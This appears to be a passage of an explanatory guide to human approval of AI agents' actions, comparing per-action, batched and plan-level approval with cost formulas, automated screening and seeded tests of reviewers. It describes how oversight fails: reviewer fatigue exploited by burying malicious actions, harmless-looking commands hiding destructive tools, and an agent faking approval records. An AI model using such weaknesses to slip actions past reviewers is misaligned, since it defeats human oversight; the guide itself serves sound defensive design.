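In a test where the agent tried to email a new recipient, "allow similar" reduced successful attacks from 20% to 0% with a fairly attentive reviewer, but raised them from 30% to 70% with the careless one. Although these reviewers were simulated, the result is worth taking seriously because advance approval also covers later uses, so one careless "allow similar" can do more damage.

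The researchers also simulated fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the software asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. The ranking of the policies changed when they assumed more or less fatigue, so these figures don't establish how often an agent should ask.

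ASU shows one action per screen and by default allows only one open request per session, so the study didn't test batches either. However, a gateway could record ten calls as easily as one.

### The delay that comes back

Checking a call takes milliseconds, but waiting for a reviewer after a mismatch can take minutes. With the busy reviewer from the earlier calculations, approving the supplier job's 40 actions in four batches of ten delays it by 1,760 seconds. Suppose eight of those actions no longer match what was approved when the agent tries to run them. If the reviewer approves each one separately, with 240 seconds of waiting and 20 of reading, the delay rises to 3,840 seconds. If the software sets the eight aside and presents them together at the end, it rises only to 2,160 seconds.

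Both totals are far below the 10,400 seconds of per-action approval. Even with separate requests, about 33 of the 40 actions would have to mismatch before batching stopped saving time. Plan-level approval stays faster than batching only if there are far fewer mismatches. Approving the plan takes 300 seconds, but six separate stops make it slower overall than batches of ten.

The number of mismatches depends partly on how precisely the software tracks changes. Terraform's serial number covers its whole record, so once one plan is applied, any others based on the same record are out of date. If the supplier list had a single version number, running the first batch would invalidate any other batches the reviewer had already approved. With a version number for each supplier, only actions that depend on a changed record would need to be reviewed again. The software needs a complete list of the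 records each action depends on. The deletion in action 39, for example, depends on both 1187 and 3512.

A fresh request can also be quick to read if it shows what has changed. Terraform has no direct way to compare two plans. In the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, someone whose plan had gone out of date after a couple of days was advised to print the old and new plans and compare the text. An agent's approval screen could show the old and new email address side by side, along with the rest of the action in case the change affects its meaning.

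The agent can sometimes keep working while it waits. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, the instructions named a test site where the agent had separate permission to publish. When the service refused to publish to the real site, the agents used the test site in 11 of 12 cases. In the supplier job, the reviewer could let the agent save a refused email as a draft and continue with any work that doesn't depend on that email.

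## Choosing an approval scheme and testing it

Someone who sets up approvals for an agent, or judges an existing set-up, can work through these steps:

1. Sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how far their effects reach.
2. Find out which actions depend on the results of earlier ones, since these set the minimum number of stops.
3. Log waiting time and reading time separately.
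4. Choose a scheme for each group of actions.
5. Test what reviewers catch, and repeat the test regularly.

### Sorting the actions

An action's *reach* is the range of people and systems it affects. Correcting a copy of the supplier list affects nobody yet, correcting the real list affects the department, and sending an email affects people outside it. AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run but the software notifies someone, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

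People will disagree about where some actions belong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a test in which a language model labelled 125 deliberately difficult coding actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but two colleagues could easily differ in the same way over whether an agent may install a software package. It makes sense for two people to sort the list independently and discuss the actions they placed differently.

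The same work simulates how asking too often could backfire. Its simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gradually tires. When the software asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show that they do, or what percentage of actions the software should ask real people about.

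### How far the catch rate can fall

Batching saves time but may lower the catch rate. To compare the two, a team has to put a price on both. For a job that may contain one harmful action, the expected cost of an approval scheme is

```
cost  =  delay × value of time
       + chance of a harmful action × (1 − catch rate) × loss
```

Switching from per-action approval to batches reduces the first part and may increase the second. Batching pays if

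```
fall in catch rate  <        time saved × value of time
                       ----------------------------------------
                         chance of a harmful action × loss
```

Batches of ten save 144 minutes on the supplier job for the busy reviewer, who takes four minutes to turn to each request. Suppose each minute is worth $1, and 2% of such jobs contain a harmful action that would cost $50,000. The time saved is worth $144 per job, and the expected loss without review is $1,000 per job. Batching is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches by less than 14.4 percentage points. If the harmful action would cost $500,000, the limit is 1.44 points.

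| Source of the saving | Time saved | Tolerable fall, $50,000 loss | Tolerable fall, $500,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer waits, busy reviewer | 144 min | 14.4 points | 1.44 points |
| Fewer waits, reviewer at the screen | 1.8 min | 0.18 points | 0.018 points |
| Skimming at 5 seconds an action instead of 20 | 10 min | 1 point | 0.1 points |

Skimming is not worthwhile for either reviewer. Someone who reads four times as fast would have to catch almost exactly as many mistakes as before to justify the ten minutes saved. A reviewer already at the screen gains so little from batching that almost any drop in the catch rate cancels the gain, although grouping the actions might still help that reviewer spot mistakes such as the double deletion.

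The results depend heavily on how much a minute is worth. If the agent works overnight and nobody needs the supplier list until morning, the job's delay doesn't matter and only the reviewer's time counts. A simple average is also a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the organisation.

In the $50,000 case, if reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, batch approval would cost less than per-action approval even if they caught nothing in the batch. Their catch rate couldn't fall by the 14.4 points needed to cancel the batch's savings. But a batch review that caught nothing would still delay the job by 29 minutes, so having no approval would cost even less. Per-action approval would also cost more than no approval, because it would prevent $136 of expected loss but cost $173 in delay.

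This supports better checking at least as much as it supports batching. If better evidence on the screen raised the catch rate from 13.6% to the 75.8% that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, it would prevent another $622 of expected loss per job, over four times what batching saves. At their median decision time of 33.2 seconds, the reviewer would spend about nine more minutes reading, and an increase of one percentage point in the catch rate would cover the cost of that time. The full improvement is unlikely in everyday use, because half the requests in their test were harmful. Still, a team with time to improve only one thing should probably start with the screen.

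### Four schemes for the supplier job

The same formula can compare complete schemes. The table below applies it to the busy reviewer, with a 2% chance of one harmful action and a loss of $50,000. It assumes the harmful action is equally likely to resemble each of the four mistakes in the supplier job: the wrong bank account, the leaked price list, the deleted branch and the double deletion.

| Scheme | Delay | Cost of delay | Kinds of mistake the reviewer sees | Expected loss | Total |
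|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action separately | 10,400 s | $173 | 4 of 4 | $433 | $606 |
| Batches of ten, item by item | 1,760 s | $29 | 4 of 4 | $433 | $462 |
| One merged decision on all 40 | 1,040 s | $17 | 4 of 4 | $433 | $450 |
| Plan, then deletions and emails item by item | 1,100 s | $18 | 3 of 4 | $575 | $593 |

In the last scheme, the reviewer approves the plan, then a list of six deletions and a list of ten emails. The 24 corrections run without further approval.

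Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for single requests | 56.7% | Measured by Hossain and colleagues with 20 volunteers who saw the exact arguments |
| Catch rate in batches | 56.7% | Assumed to be the same |
| Reading time per action | 20 s | Assumed, but close to the 23.4 s measured with the same screen |
| Waiting time per request | 240 s | Assumed |
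| Reading time for the plan | 60 s | Assumed |
| Chance of a harmful action, loss, value of time | 2%, $50,000, $1 a minute | Assumed |

A team can replace the waiting and reading times with figures from its own logs within a week or two. The catch rate in batches matters more and is harder to measure. Approving each action becomes cheaper than approving batches of ten only if batching lowers the catch rate from 56.7% to below 42.3%.

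The merged decision has the shortest delay in the table only because the table assumes that the reviewer approves the batch the first time. If the reviewer refuses it once and has to read it all again, the delay rises to 2,080 seconds, which is longer than with item-by-item batches. Refusals would be common. Hossain's volunteers also refused 10% of harmless requests, and a reviewer who objected to 10% of lines would approve a batch of 40 harmless actions only about 1.5% of the time. With item-by-item decisions, the same reviewer would refuse about four of the harmless actions, and the agent could propose them again in one extra batch that takes 320 seconds.

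The plan scheme saves $11 of delay compared with item-by-item batches, but it adds $142 of expected loss because nobody sees the wrong bank account number. If two of the corrections change bank details, adding them to one of the lists takes 40 seconds and reduces the total from $593 to $452. The reviewer still doesn't see the other 22 corrections.

That total is only $10 below the total for item-by-item batches, a difference too small to rely on with inputs this rough. The table also leaves out the plan's value in exposing a misunderstood goal, because none of the four mistakes is of that kind. A department that has often had to redo an agent's work has good reason to favour the plan.

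### A different scheme for each group

The best arrangement for the supplier job is therefore a mixture:

| Actions | Can anyone undo them? | Reach | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up records | Nothing to undo | None | Standing rule: allow |
| 22 corrections to addresses and tax numbers | Yes, from a saved copy | Department | Run on a copy, with an early check of the first five |
| 2 corrections to bank details | Only until someone pays an invoice | Accounts department and supplier | Item by item, beside a recent invoice |
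| 6 deletions | Only with a backup | Department | Item by item, with matching records together |
| 10 emails | No | Suppliers | Item by item |
| Attaching a file to an email to a supplier | No | Suppliers | Standing rule: never |

The reviewer can check the bank details, deletions and emails in one sitting. Including the plan review, this takes two waits and 900 seconds in total. The early check of the corrections adds 340 seconds if it needs its own stop. Entering any new bank details from suppliers' replies still needs a separate stop.

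When several rules apply to one action, the order in which the software checks them matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sending any remaining actions to a person. The software would then stop an email with an attachment even if it was addressed to an approved supplier. An action nobody had thought of would go to a person, unlike in the experiment on standing rules.

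Each approval request also needs a time limit so that the agent doesn't stall indefinitely when the reviewer is away. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For the deletions and emails, the safe default is to leave them undone. If the software instead approved requests automatically after an hour, actions would go ahead without review whenever the reviewer was busy for that long.

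For reversible actions, a delay can replace the approval prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel the action before it runs. This suits someone who is watching the screen, but if a reviewer takes four minutes to look, a ten-second countdown will end and the action will run before they see it.

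### What automated screening can take over

An automatic check between the standing rules and the reviewer can block many harmful actions before anyone has to read them. Anthropic's check missed 17% of harmful actions in its March test on 52 real cases. At that miss rate, and with a loss of $500,000, the break-even fall in the reviewer's catch rate rises from 1.44 to 8.5 percentage points, because far fewer harmful actions reach the reviewer. That check screens coding commands, though, and nobody has shown that it would do as well on supplier records.

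A check that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With no approval, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did, but the researchers used a different model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own version might do better or worse.

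Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A language model compares those changes with the user's request, and Caper keeps them or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the auto mode classifier, harm fell to 6.9%.

Wu and colleagues also gave each dangerous task a *safe twin*, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A language model that saw the conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it also saw the report of effects, it blocked 1%. The extra evidence made the check safer and reduced false rejections. Hossain's volunteers also caught more when they could see more, but their false rejections rose. A list of observed effects beside each action would probably help a human reviewer too, although Wu and colleagues tested only automatic ones.

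Caper's inventors ran these tests, and each system attempted each task only once. Caper's isolated copy has no network connection, so it can show that a program tried to send something but not what happens once a supplier receives it.

Automatic checks have particular trouble determining whether the user agreed to an action. Anthropic examined its check's misses in March and found that in most of them, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction can judge this more reliably if the approval request makes the consequence clear. A person may also know things that aren't in any file, such as that a supplier changed banks last week.

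But people may still approve the hard cases they are given. In the experiment on standing rules, the automatic reviewer sent people all seven actions that went beyond the request, and people approved nearly half. Removing nearly three-quarters of the harmless prompts didn't make people any stricter.

Anthropic's check works in two stages. In the March figures, the fast first stage missed 6.6% of harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A person replacing the second stage would have to review about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions and catch 89% of the flagged harmful ones to match its miss rate. It seems better to keep the second stage and reserve the reviewer for actions that could do enough damage to justify a stop regardless of the check's result.

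Standing rules can also let actions skip the screening. A rule that allows every Python command would do this, so Anthropic suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The person who gets the approval prompts should know why they are appearing, because an agent that is blocked repeatedly may be confused or under an attacker's influence.

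### Testing reviewers with seeded requests

A team can't get the catch rate from the approval log, and real harmful actions are too rare to measure it with. A team that rechecked 1,000 approved actions might find one mistake. It can instead plant requests that look harmful but can't do anything, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Airports have long done something similar. Their software adds pictures of weapons and other forbidden items to X-ray images of real bags, records whether the security officer notices, and tells the officer immediately. Regulators have also taken up the general idea. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, calls for regular audits of human oversight of agents. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

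For the supplier job, a seeded test could work like this:

1. The software holds back a real request and displays an invented one in its place, such as the deletion of a supplier that is still trading.
2. The reviewer approves or refuses it, and the software records the answer.
3. Nothing runs in either case. The software tells the reviewer that this was a test and what the right answer was.
4. The software displays the real request for a separate decision.

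The last step matters because the reviewer hasn't yet seen the real action. If a system builds its approval screen from a stored call, the seeded request should be a special record with no call attached. Only the testing software should be able to create such a record, because an agent that could create one could show the reviewer one action and run another.

The seeded requests have to look genuine, because if reviewers learn to recognise them, the measured catch rate will be much too high. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists signs that a picture has been added to an X-ray image, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed items. Reviewers could similarly recognise a seeded deletion by a record number that doesn't exist or an unusual layout.

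The tests should also cover the kinds of mistake that matter, which could include a wrong account number, an unexpected recipient, and a pair of deletions that are harmful only together. A team could add safe actions that resemble these mistakes, such as deleting a genuine duplicate, to measure the false rejection rate. Without them, a reviewer who refuses anything unusual would score very well.

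Estimating a catch rate takes more tests than people might expect. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

```
number of tests  =  1.96² × c × (1 − c) ÷ margin²

c = 14%, margin = 5 points:
1.96² × 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 0.05²  =  about 185
```

If one request in 200 is a test and a reviewer handles 40 requests a day, that reviewer gets one test a week. At that rate, 185 tests take one reviewer over three and a half years, and ten reviewers a little over four months. The pooled result would describe the team as a whole. With so few reviewers, the true margin of error is probably wider, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends pooling airport data to get a large enough sample, and using a large, representative set of items.

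Comparing two schemes takes even more tests. With catch rates near 57%, a team would need about 90 tests under each scheme to estimate the difference to within 14.4 percentage points, and about 9,100 to estimate it to within 1.44. A team can therefore check whether batching is acceptable when the possible loss is $50,000, but not realistically when it is $500,000. It would be safer to approve the few actions that could lose $500,000 separately, with the best available evidence.

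For a fair comparison, the team should randomly assign jobs to each scheme and put seeded requests at different places in the batches. Running many tests in a short period would produce results sooner, but it would also weaken the low-prevalence effect and so raise the catch rate, which airports rely on. A team that wants to know how reviewers perform on ordinary days should keep tests rare, or at least assume that the measured catch rate is probably too high.

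Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still missed most of the dangerous commands, so telling people about tests doesn't necessarily spoil the results. Secret tests could also make reviewers distrust the system, especially if managers judged individual reviewers on a few missed tests.

### Signs that review is failing

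Between tests, the approval log can give early warnings. Each has an innocent explanation that someone should check before drawing conclusions.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time keeps falling | The reviewer knows the job better | Whether the time is still long enough to read the request, and whether seeded catches have fallen too |
| Long runs of approvals | The agent rarely makes mistakes | Whether the runs are longer than the reviewer's usual refusal rate predicts |
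| Refusals only near the top of lists | The riskiest actions come first | Whether similar actions lower down get the same treatment |
| More requests waiting for an answer | The agent has more work | Whether reviewers start approving faster as the queue grows |

Breast screening specialists read faster as a long sitting went on and lost little or no sensitivity, so a moderate drop in reading time may be harmless. But a reviewer who approves ten requests in ten seconds, when each includes a supplier's full email, probably hasn't read them.

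A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random has about a 5% chance of approving any given 100 in a row, and about a 1% chance of approving any given 150. A reviewer with thousands of logged decisions will therefore have a few long runs of approvals by chance. A sudden increase in the number of such runs is more worrying than any single run.

Refusals clustered near the top of a list are the easiest sign to misread, because the list should put risky actions first. The software can correct for this by shuffling similar actions within each group, such as the 22 routine corrections. If the reviewer reads them all equally carefully, refusals should be spread evenly through the group. Six refusals would then all fall in the first half only about 1.6% of the time, so a team that sees this should try shorter lists.
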